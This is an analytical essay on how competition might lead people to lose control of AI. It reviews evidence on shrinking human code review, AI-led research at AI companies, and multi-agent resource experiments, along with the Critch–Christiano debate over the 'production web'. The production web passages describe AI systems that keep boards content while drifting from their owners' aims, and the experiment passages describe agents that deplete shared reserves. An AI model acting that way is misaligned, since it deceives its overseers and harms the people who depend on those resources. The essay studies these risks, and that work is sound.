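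Human review shrank because there was too much to read, not simply because reviewers trusted AI more than their colleagues. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, AI-written changes were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

Less human review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These crude measures could miss security flaws or code that becomes hard to maintain years later. But they are what a manager sees, and if nothing seems to go wrong, she has little reason to restore the old checks, as in Hendrycks's story.

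The study provides less evidence about competition, because the pressure came from the company's own management and He and colleagues did not examine whether rivals had forced management to act. A company with no competitors would also drop a check that cost more than it saved. Researchers would have to compare companies facing strong and weak competition to measure how much difference it makes, and this study covers only one company. That company also had an unusually generous AI budget, so others may change more slowly.

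Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern across 224 organisations that publish AI software on the code-sharing site GitHub. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but they wrote less than half as many comments per thousand lines reviewed as before. The decline in comments was somewhat larger for changes known to involve AI.

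Fewer comments could mean that reviewers were paying less attention, or that the code had fewer problems. Comments also declined on changes with no detectable use of AI, though AI probably wrote some of these too. A clearer warning is that people reviewed a smaller share of the changes from accounts that submitted them in bulk, mostly with automation tools. That share fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30% by the end, or to around 40% among projects active throughout.

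### How much AI does inside AI companies

The companies that build AI have gone furthest in handing work to it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Google and OpenAI also say that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues.

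These figures show who writes the code, but they reveal much less about who decides what to build. An engineer who asks for a button that exports a spreadsheet has made the main decision, even if Claude makes a hundred smaller ones while building it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

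Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI directs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involved, to level 5, where AI works without any human. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At level 3, AI does large parts of the work under close direction, and more than 90% of the research and development was at that level or above. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

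The company built this index from its own records, including Slack messages (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 2026). It also acknowledges the risk of using AI to assess AI's work (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The direction of change is therefore more credible than the exact percentage. Human supervision at level 4 may also be weaker than it sounds because, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, the definition requires a person to approve the result but not to understand it.

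Anthropic has some evidence that automated review works. Claude now reviews every proposed code change before the company merges it. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Human engineers had missed these bugs, so replacing a human check with an automated one could improve the product in at least some cases. A company may therefore accept a loss of human control because the quality of its product doesn't suffer.

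### Military targeting

Armies have even stronger reasons to decide quickly, since an enemy may shoot first. The best-known evidence comes from *'Lavender'*, Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine, which draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said an AI system that identified suspected militants in Gaza had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

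If the officers' account is right, human approval had become almost entirely a formality. However, the pressure came from a demand for more targets, and Israel's opponent had no comparable AI to keep up with. The case is therefore evidence that a high volume of decisions can make human approval meaningless, but not that an AI race causes this.

### Why organisations might keep control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a strong case against expecting this kind of delegation to happen quickly. They argue that inventing a capable AI system is only the first step. Companies must then build products with it, workers must learn to use them, and organisations must change how they operate. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around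 it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes can kill people.

They also think that a company with poor control of its AI will often lose money through errors, lawsuits and lost customers. Self-driving cars are an example. Uber ended its programme after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. Cruise lost its permit to operate driverless cars in California after one of its cars dragged a woman along the road, and it later dropped out too. Waymo, which had moved more cautiously, went on to expand.

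Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without approving its every action. Engineers can limit an AI system's permissions, monitor it, and build in automatic stops, as they already do with other machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. On this view, the fact that only 50 transcripts a week reach people at Anthropic could be a sign of efficient control.

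Several of the findings fit their account. The company that He and colleagues studied needed ten months to reach its target even with unlimited access to AI tools. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in newer parts of the company's software but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Most changes still had a human reviewer at the end. No company in this evidence has replaced its chief executive with AI, as companies do in Critch's scenario.

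But a company suffers in the market only for mistakes that people can notice and trace to it. When a car hits a pedestrian, there is a victim and a police report, and an official can withdraw a permit. When a company's staff gradually stop understanding its software, no single event reveals the problem, and sales may keep rising. The evidence from software fits Hendrycks better in this respect, because human checks decreased while the usual measures of success improved or held steady. Software also suits delegation because developers can test a change automatically and undo it if it fails. A hospital or a nuclear power plant has far more to lose from a single mistake, and the law often requires a qualified person to take responsibility.

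Companies could keep more control if they were willing to slow down. Bodkin and colleagues propose surprise audits in which developers must explain their work to an outside expert without AI's help. If nobody on the team understands an important part, the company stops releasing anything that depends on it until somebody does. A company wouldn't need many audits. If teams would fail a quarter of the time, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. But no AI company has tried this yet, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition could lead companies to weaken the audits.

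The pressure to delegate may be weakest for the biggest decisions. A company that chooses ten major projects a year can spend weeks on each choice, however fast its AI writes code. But AI may still become better at such choices. Anthropic asked its models what they would have done next at 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test favours the models because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, but that does less to explain the improvement over five months.

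Experts disagree about how far this will go. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found no consensus on whether automating AI research will make progress accelerate or level off. Even if people still make the most important decisions, they may have to rely on information that only AI can gather and summarise. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that his colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". Leaders who depend on AI in this way could have no means of checking what it tells them, however long they spend on a decision.

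## Whether companies with obedient AI could still stop serving people

The second half of premise 3 is that competition would also make companies cut what serves people, such as pensions for former staff, support for local towns and payments to human shareholders. The best-known story of how that might happen is the production web, which Andrew Critch described in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

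### The production web

In the story, rival software companies start selling management assistants, programs that analyze a firm's cash flow and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Soon the assistants manage the staff directly, and managers have automated most of their own jobs. Firms that don't use the assistants fall behind their competitors, so almost every industry adopts them.

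The most automated firms make deals faster than anyone else, and increasingly make them with each other. Some provide raw materials, buildings or electricity, while others use robots to manufacture almost anything. Together they can operate without any other firms. Within a few years, most of them have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

People benefit enormously at first because goods become so cheap, but the low prices also make the firms harder to restrain. Antitrust policy in the story is based on harm to consumers, so prosecutors have little case against firms that sell so cheaply. The firms also stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and pay each other in digital currencies. These payments leave no trail for auditors, and even the firms' own boards can't tell whom the firms serve.

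By the time people are sure that something is wrong, the firms have well-defended facilities and supply everyone's basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The firms no longer have to please people, and less and less of what they do benefits people. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and even the oxygen in the air, none of which machines need, until people can no longer survive.

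Critch told several versions of this story, and people lose control in all of them, whoever automates first. In one, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and how this will benefit society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. The fastest version takes little more than a year and ends with factories that build more factories across the Earth's surface.

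### A process that continues whoever takes part

Critch calls what these versions have in common a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues when someone interferes with one part, and agent-agnostic because it does not depend on who carries out which part. In his example of friends walking to a restaurant, the people at the front choose the way, but the group still arrives even if different people lead at different times.

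In the production web, competition pushes companies to automate the economy. If one bank insists on human clerks, companies move their business to a bank that doesn't, and if every bank insists, they find another way to pay each other. Critch compares this pressure to a control loop. Whenever a company slows down, faster ones take its business, and overall production speeds up again.

On this view, replacing one director or repairing one company's AI would change very little. Critch suggests two remedies, and he thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary. Developers could give every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside, and governments or industries could reduce the competitive pressure. He also notes that some processes of this kind are good. For example, if companies competed to provide better ways of regulating AI, regulation might keep up with the technology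 whichever company succeeded.

The concept describes a pattern but doesn't show how strong the competitive pressure is. One commenter on the post objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy will always make the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a firm that has dismissed all its staff. Another commenter wanted a study of one such process, with evidence that it exists.

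### Where the profits go

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a more basic objection in the comments. He asked what happens to the wealth the firms produce, and why shareholders end up with nothing if their company's AI is aligned with them, meaning roughly that it obeys them.

Christiano agreed that an aligned company would automate everything, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition can determine how a firm produces things without determining who gets the proceeds. Suppose a firm makes a profit of $10 billion, and its shareholders want to spend $1 billion and reinvest the rest. An obedient AI pays them the $1 billion. If water later becomes scarce, the AI should work as hard to secure water for the shareholders as to secure electricity for the factories.

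Critch's story does explain why the companies stop serving people, but the explanation depends on AI that no longer does what its owners intend. He wrote that the firms' true objectives were huge, opaque networks of numbers, which training had tuned to yield productive business practices. Christiano took this to mean that the firms pursue production for its own sake, whatever their owners want, and he seems to be right. The original story therefore doesn't show that competition between companies with obedient AI would end in the same way.

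However, his objection holds only for shareholders. A worker who owns no shares has no claim on an obedient firm's profits. If the firm dismisses him and outbids him for land and water on its shareholders' behalf, its AI has done what its owners wanted. In Bales's terms, the worker may be incapacitated while the shareholders prosper. Christiano asked what had happened to taxes in the story, since governments already transfer large sums from people who save a lot to people who save little. Those transfers could keep the worker fed, but they depend on the government, not on the firm obeying its shareholders.

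### Why nobody warns the board

Christiano then asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading. The outcome would be catastrophic for the companies as well as humanity, so the AI would have good reason to seek the board's help.

Critch answered that the board would already have told the AI to stop asking. At first, the board meets regularly with the AI to correct its course. Then the board notices that these meetings slow the company down, and it tells the AI to act without them more and more often. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board replies, "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it. Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle, presumably because it restricts what competitors may agree to.

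Christiano considers an AI that behaves like this a clear case of misalignment. It keeps the board content from day to day while drifting further from what the board really wants. He compared it to someone who takes your belongings and won't give them back when you ask. If checking on that person every day is the only way to prevent this, they were never on your side.

Another commenter suspected that the two men had different kinds of check-in in mind. An AI may be only slightly misaligned if it needs check-ins that a small team can do in a couple of days, but it has a much more serious fault if each check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training it.

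Competition may force a board to stop approving every contract, but the board could still spend one day every three months telling the AI what the shareholders want. The company would keep trading in the meantime, so it would lose almost nothing. Critch's argument holds for a well-behaved AI only if four meetings a year are too few to keep the company doing what its shareholders want. That could happen if the company changes drastically between meetings, or if the board can no longer understand what the AI tells it.

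### How small errors build up

Critch also thought that Christiano was treating alignment as something an AI either has or lacks, whereas Critch saw it as a matter of degree. In his story, each board accepts a little less alignment to keep up with the others. He warned that a number very close to 1 may behave quite differently from 1 itself, since 0.9999 to the power of one million is practically zero, while 1 to any power is still 1.

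Suppose each step a company takes preserves 99.99% of what its owners care about, and the next step starts from what is left.

| Number of steps | Share of the owners' aims that remains |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero |

Errors build up in this way only if each is added to those before it, as might happen if one AI system designed the next, which designed another, with a little lost every time. If a company instead made a million separate purchases, and each wasted 0.01% of the money spent on it, the company would still waste only 0.01% of its total spending.

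Errors in different directions also largely cancel out. If each step were equally likely to move the company 0.01% towards its owners' aims or 0.01% away from them, the typical drift after a million steps would be about 10%. To cause the collapse in the table, competition would have to push most errors the same way, for instance towards faster production.

Correction also prevents the collapse. A board that put the AI back on course after every 100 steps would never lose more than about 1%. The cancelled check-ins are therefore central to Critch's case, because they would have stopped small errors from accumulating. Critch acknowledged that a nearly aligned AI might notice and correct its own errors without a board, but doubted that it would do so unless it was already very close to perfect alignment.

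Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he didn't think the errors in the production web story were small. He argued that its AI systems know they could do much better for their owners and don't care. He concluded that the story is dangerous exactly to the extent that these systems are misaligned.

### Owners who ask for the wrong thing

A different commenter questioned whether companies aim to benefit their shareholders even now. Companies mostly try to raise the value of their shares, which can hurt shareholders in other ways. A shareholder may live beside a factory that poisons her while its profits push up the share price, or she may be a customer of a company that locks in its customers and then raises its prices.

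A shareholder may also own shares in a company's rivals. Suppose she has $1,000 in each of two competitors, and one raises its value by 10% by driving the other out of business. Her $2,000 is now worth $1,100, even though the surviving company succeeded by its own measure.

Legal scholars have made similar criticisms without AI in mind. *The Shareholder Value Myth* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) describes how people in business routinely repeat that companies exist to maximise shareholder wealth, and that today's share price best measures that wealth. An AI chief executive instructed to raise the share price could obey perfectly and still leave most shareholders worse off.

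This answers Christiano better than the original story does, because it doesn't require any AI to disobey. But shareholders who are short of drinking water would presumably notice and vote for a different instruction. Voting would not help if each of them held too few shares to matter, or if a company that changed its instruction lost out to competitors that kept theirs.

Critch later offered his own version, in which the AI is obedient. Two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. Within A, a group emerges that cares above all about efficient business, and its AI serves it faithfully. The change is too slow to alarm the leaders of either culture. But it makes A more productive, and by the time B feels threatened, A's leaders can no longer restrain the group. B then lets a similar group develop within its own culture. Power gradually passes to people who don't mind if humanity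 is pushed aside, and eventually they lose control too.

Christiano did not see why the efficient group would win. He argued that people who care about human welfare can also invest most of their money and spend it later, so they need not fall far behind. Critch replied that the easiest way for such people to gain influence is often to copy the efficient group or invest in it. He added that the production-minded groups in both cultures would cooperate with each other better than the cultures themselves do, because the groups' aims are simpler and shared.

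Christiano asked for a concrete example of this cooperation and rejected the one he could think of, in which manufacturers in the two countries share what they know. An American manufacturer that sold its methods to Chinese manufacturers would outcompete one that gave them away, and selling them would also benefit the United States. Unless Critch can explain what the two industries would do for each other that their countries would not, it remains unclear why the people who care least about human welfare would outcompete everyone else.

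### Whether aligned AI could arrange the cooperation

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy agreed with Christiano that the AI systems in the story were misaligned in the ordinary sense. She also argued that owners who each had an aligned AI could ask their systems to work out how to cooperate. Even an AI that was poor at cooperation would have a reason to redesign itself, as long as it saw some chance that the others would do the same. She thought it plausible that aligning each AI with its owner would then be enough to solve the problem of cooperation, though she wanted more research on this.

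Another commenter imagined an AI chief executive telling its board that continued acceleration will end badly and proposing a joint plan. It then approaches other companies, whose AI systems have independently reached the same conclusion. Critch would welcome such a bargain, since he regards the whole story as a failure to reach one. But he didn't expect good alignment to make an AI successful at bargaining, and Christiano agreed that alignment doesn't guarantee such success.

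AI systems could make an agreement easier to draft by comparing thousands of options and finding one that every company prefers to the race. Getting each company to keep to it would be harder, because AI drafting does not solve Fearon's commitment problem. A board that fears losing its market may also reject a plan that its own AI recommends. Critch expects companies to agree more easily on simple aims, such as higher production, than on complicated ones, such as protecting human values. If so, better bargaining might speed up the production web before it helped to restrain it.

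Carl Shulman, who helped develop the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, thought that governments would step in. With honest and very capable AI advisers, the leaders of a few powerful countries would learn that competition was about to kill everyone, and they already regulate companies for far less serious reasons. Shulman therefore found it very hard to see how competing corporate boards could cause Critch's disaster unless alignment had failed badly in both companies and governments.

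His argument is strongest against the ending of Critch's story, where everyone dies and so the leaders of companies and governments have as much to lose as anyone. It is weaker against an outcome where those leaders do well while most people become poor and powerless, because advisers who served the leaders faithfully might have nothing to warn them about.

### What remains in dispute

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* mathematically models situations where several people each delegate to an AI agent. It distinguishes control problems, in which an agent does not act on its owner's preferences, from cooperation problems, in which the agents work badly together. This distinction helps clarify where Christiano and Critch disagree. Christiano sees the production web as a control problem, while Critch sees it as a cooperation problem that leads each board to accept a worse control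 problem.

They agreed on a lot, despite the length of their exchange. Both thought people would handle the dangers of AI better if they could make mutually beneficial deals more often. Both accepted that better alignment would help, and that boards in the story give up some alignment for speed. They even agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run.

Part of the remaining disagreement between Critch and Christiano was about the word "aligned". Critch was willing to call an AI fairly well aligned if it followed the board's order to hurry, and Christiano was not. They disagreed more substantially about the early years of the competition. Critch believes companies and countries that neglect human values would gain enough of an advantage in those years to overwhelm the rest, while Christiano thinks the advantage is far too small. They also disagreed about which kind of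 research would do more good.

In 2021, Critch put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures gradually weakening their control over technology until humanity dies out this century. He gave a takeover of the world by a single power about 3% at most. These were personal estimates, not derived from a model. Shulman thought the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but probably wouldn't.

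### AI agents that share a resource

Experiments can test one part of this dispute, whether AI agents that each pursue their own goal will look after something they all need. The best-known test is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of a language model play fishermen who share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, then the agents see everyone's catch and discuss it. The remaining fish double at the end of the month, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

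Five agents who catch 10 tons each leave 50 tons, which double to 100, so they can go on for ever. If one of them takes 20 tons a month while the others keep to 10, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40, which is less than the 60 they want to catch. The greedy agent gets at most 60 tons before the fish run out, compared with 120 if it had kept to 10 a month for a year. Even a completely selfish agent should therefore hold back if it can see far enough ahead.

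Most of the 15 models never kept the resource going for twelve months. Piatti and colleagues had each model play the fishing game and two equivalent ones, about grazing and river pollution, five times each. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, succeeding in eight of its 15 runs, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus succeeded in seven. The weakest models emptied the lake in the first month.

Piatti and colleagues traced most of the failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of a catch. The models did better when a prompt made them consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Talking to each other also helped, reducing overuse by 21%. These findings support Kosoy's view, because more capable agents should be better at predicting long-term effects and negotiating.

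A second experiment came closer to Critch's worry about competition. Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to establish a way of sharing, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to everyone else's welfare. The share of runs that lasted a year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average agent's total catch fell from 66 units to 35. But the newcomer did not always force the others to copy it. In one of the better runs, it took a large catch at first and then cut back after the others argued with it.

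GovSim, however, leaves out the selection that Critch relies on. In the production web, a firm that takes more this year has more factories next year and can drive its rivals out, whereas a fisherman in GovSim who takes more fish doesn't become able to catch more later.

*Cooperate or Collapse* is also more than two years old, and its models are far behind today's. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *Draining the Energy Commons*. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 each ran a household-like unit that produces surplus electricity by day and needs power at night. Each agent could store energy for itself, add to or draw from a shared reserve, or reduce its own demand. Its only instruction was to keep its own electricity service going. The reserve replenished itself fastest at a moderate level and more slowly when nearly empty.

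All three models preserved the reserve as long as demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate, but drained it when demand was 20% higher. Over the first twelve rounds, their requests averaged 1.21 times what the reserve could replace. The reserve fell below its most productive level between the fifth and seventh rounds, and the agents later had less power for themselves.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then calculated what ideal players would have done, first if they maximised the benefit to the whole group, and then if each cared only about its own supply and valued the next round 95% as much as the present one. Both kinds of player kept the reserve going. The real agents behaved more like players who care much less about the future, so they fell short of what was best for themselves as well as for the group.

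Both sides of the 2021 exchange could cite this result. Christiano could point out that an agent that ruins its own electricity supply serves its owner poorly, and that a better agent would not do it. Critch could answer that no single request looks wrong. A board reviewing the requests one at a time would find each agent meeting its needs for the night, and would learn of the problem only when the reserve ran low.

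However, the agents could not talk, trade or see what the others had taken, whereas companies can sign contracts and watch prices. Two of the three models were also small, cheap versions, so the strongest systems of 2026 might have done better.

In a real market, an owner who orders restraint may just leave the resource for competitors to take. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes AI agents that manage different energy businesses and draw on the same reservoir. An agent that respects the limit soon loses out to agents that take more. The framework therefore recommends rules that bind every participant, rather than reliance on each owner's instructions. This is reasoning about how such systems would behave, not a measurement, but it matches the fourth premise, that one leader cannot usefully stop alone.

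Most of these games also make the agents equal, which rival companies rarely are. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a single model for every agent in a team because differences in ability might by themselves lead some agents to exploit others. GovSim gives all its fishermen the same rights. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) introduces a game in which one agent may take everything left in the pool. This better represents a company that controls a supply of water or chips.

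*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) is the most direct test of Kosoy's proposal. It extends GovSim so that the agents can govern themselves. Five agents fish, discuss rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can fine an agent for catching too much, transfer fish from one agent to another or expel an agent. In the hardest version, the lake cannot feed all five.

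The agents readily wrote laws that would have saved the group, including laws to expel members, but then voted them down. Giving the models more time to reason helped somewhat, as did starting the group with resources in a common treasury. The main difficulty was therefore getting the agents to adopt an agreement, whereas Kosoy's argument might lead one to expect that it would be designing one.

Voting against expelling a colleague who will then starve may be reasonable. The agents voiced ethical concerns throughout, and human voters might well have done the same. Companies that agreed to slow down would sacrifice much less, since each would give up some growth but stay in business. They might find an agreement easier to accept than the fishermen did, but a company that expected to win the race would still have a reason to vote no.

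## Whether states would still need their people

A worker who owns no shares in an automated company would depend on the government to tax the company and support him. Governments now need people like him as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI met those needs, he would have to rely on elections, courts and the goodwill of officials.

### How war gave people bargaining power

The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers built their states largely by preparing for war. A king needed money and soldiers from his subjects. He could take them by force, but doing so was expensive, and merchants could hide their wealth or move it abroad. Rulers often found it cheaper to bargain, for example by giving an assembly a say over taxes in return for its help in raising them.

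*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, uses Tilly's account to explain why modern states serve their citizens as well as they do. An industrial economy needs workers who can read, and a mass army needs soldiers willing to fight, so states had reasons to open schools and extend political rights. Autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law, and both countries became democracies about two generations later.

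Governments that spent money on their people did not always mean to empower them. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues that many states expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience. But even a government that only wants obedience needs something from its people and has to spend money on them to get it.

### When the winning form of state is bad for people

If competition between states helped people because states needed them, it could also harm people once states needed them less. *Anarchy as Architect*, by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), argues more generally that states live under anarchy, with no higher authority to protect them, so each must organise itself in whatever way helps it compete or risk losing to states that do. Kulveit and colleagues quote its line that "what is effective becomes mandatory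 whether or not it is good for people". A technology that seems beneficial can make people worse off if it gives unequal societies an advantage over more equal ones.

Farming may be an early example. It fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, and rulers could store and tax grain, so farming societies could support armies and drive foragers out. Yet skeletons suggest that early farmers were often shorter and sicker than the foragers they replaced. In Prussia, by contrast, mass armies helped ordinary people. After Napoleon defeated the country in 1806, its government began to abolish serfdom, partly because reformers thought free men would make better soldiers.

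Competition has also eliminated whole types of political organisation. *Institutional selection in international relations* (Spruyt, 1994) explains how states with a single ruler and fixed borders gained an advantage over alternatives such as leagues of trading cities. A sovereign could impose common weights and measures, which made trade easier, and a richer economy could pay for more war. This advantage did not depend on whether people liked living under kings.

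Dafoe summarised the mechanism in an interview with 80,000 Hours: technology opens a door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Japan's rulers had restricted foreign trade and technology for more than two centuries when American steam-powered warships arrived in 1853. Fifteen years later a new government took power and soon introduced conscription, compulsory schooling and modern industry.

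In *Technological Change and the International System*, the political scientists Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad examine two hundred years of data and find that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among more states. They also find that governments promote new technology more when they worry about foreign competition. This suggests that rivalry would lead states to adopt AI faster, but it does not establish that people would be worse off as a result.

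The argument also requires that states suffer serious harm if they choose a less competitive form. That was true of many European states before 1800, but it is less true of small countries today, because conquest has become rare. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still independent. If AI made conquest or economic coercion easy again, countries like Costa Rica would be in a much weaker position.

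The same military pressure can also affect states differently. According to *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016), democracies with strong allies responded to military pressure after 1945 by cutting taxes at first and shifting spending towards social programmes. Later they could raise taxes under a new bargain with their citizens. Autocracies with strong allies raised taxes immediately and took as much as they could, but failed to build lasting fiscal institutions. People with more political power seem to have got better terms from their governments under the same military threat.

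States whose people can push back against their rulers may even be the stronger competitors. *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2017) models a contest between a state's rulers and the rest of society. In the model, states develop the greatest capacity when neither side wins and both must keep growing stronger. The rulers of a despotic state face little opposition, so they have less reason to increase its capacity. This favors democracies as long as ordinary people are strong enough to compete with their rulers. If AI weakened people and strengthened rulers, the contest could end, and a country might become despotic even without foreign pressure.

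### What keeps institutions serving people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning from the state to the economy and culture. They call a social system aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, and they identify two things that keep it aligned. People steer it deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting companies or choosing what to buy. People also influence it because it cannot work without them. The paper suggests that this second influence may matter more and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state without it.

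A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and she can pay for it because she also does useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. So people produce most of the economy's output and decide what most of it is for.

If AI took over her job and the barista's, the customer could no longer threaten to strike, and with less money to spend she would have less effect on what companies make. Companies would compete for customers who still had money, and these might increasingly be other automated companies buying chips and electricity.

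Competition between companies drives this change, but two other pressures add to it. Employers must pay social security contributions and follow safety rules when they hire people, and they have few equivalent obligations when they use AI. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to have soon. A student who expects AI to do most translation is unlikely to spend five years learning Japanese. Companies then find fewer good translators and have another reason to use AI.

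Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking influence on what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy as a whole booms. Absolute disempowerment is close to what Bales calls incapacitation, while relative disempowerment resembles disenfranchisement, though people may keep some influence.

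Their account of culture starts from the idea that beliefs and customs compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, as a good recipe or a way of settling disputes does, while others spread by exploiting human weaknesses, as parasites do. Until now, the harm a belief could do has been limited because a community that adopted a ruinous one tended to lose out to other communities, and the belief disappeared with it.

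AI could weaken that limit by producing and passing on ideas without human help. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody, sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training material for later models. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after only a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but a more harmful pattern could spread in the same way.

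AI could also make culture change too fast for people to learn which parts of it are bad for them. Society took decades to recognise the dangers of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. AI systems could test thousands of versions of a political message and keep the most persuasive one before anyone understood why it worked.

People could lose influence over human culture even if it survived. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who use modern tools to make more elaborate art and reach wider audiences, but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

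For the state, they describe three things that people now supply and AI might replace.

| What people supply | How it protects them | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| **Taxes** | The government gains when people are healthy, educated and productive | AI companies provide most of the revenue |
| **Soldiers and police** | They can refuse orders, and they have families among the population | Automated forces obey, and surveillance lets the government stop protests early |
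| **Officials and judges** | They use their own judgement, and citizens can question them | AI drafts and interprets laws that few people can follow |

All of this could happen with elections still in place. Politicians could still debate and pass laws while AI advised them on what to pass, drafted the text and interpreted existing law for them. Citizens might get better services and less crime but have little idea how to challenge a decision.

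People would also lose influence before AI replaced them completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, points out that workers will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. A member of such a team may let the AI distort her picture of a situation or make value judgements that are not really hers. If these teams are faster than people working without AI, they could still win the work. An official would then still sign each decision, even though her own values had little to do with it.

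### How one loss leads to another

People could use one social system to correct another. If AI impoverishes workers, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and distribute the money. One of the two main objections Kulveit and colleagues raise to relying on this is that influence between systems can also work against people. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to shape public attitudes and the law for decades. A company that grows rich by replacing workers could likewise spend some of the money lobbying against taxes on AI.

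Their other objection is that even if redistribution works at first, it solves the economic problem by making people much more vulnerable politically. If a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from ordinary people's wages and spending, a general strike would quickly threaten most of its revenue. Suppose AI then makes the economy much larger, and the government collects $380 billion from AI companies and $20 billion from people. It can afford to pay everyone a generous income, but a strike now threatens only 5% of its revenue, and the strikers depend on the government for their income.

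Other attempts to help have similar drawbacks. A state that regulates culture to protect people from manipulative AI gains more control over what they read and believe. Giving voters more direct power makes manipulating them a more effective way to control the state.

*Position* (2026) proposes taxing the tokens, or small pieces of text, that AI models process. It argues that governments should introduce the tax early, because they will have less reason to care about unemployed citizens once AI provides state revenue. The timing makes sense, but a successful token tax would make the government dependent on AI revenue. Citizens would be safer if the law entitled them directly to the money, so that officials could not decide each year whether to pay it.

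### What happens in countries that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their income from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them *rentier states* because they live on rents such as oil revenue. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the comparison to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. The title refers to the *resource curse*, the finding that many countries rich in oil or minerals are governed worse than one would expect from their wealth. Drago and Laine argue that powerful people invest in schools, hospitals and roads largely because they profit from a productive population, and that once AI does the productive work, these people can profit without the investment.

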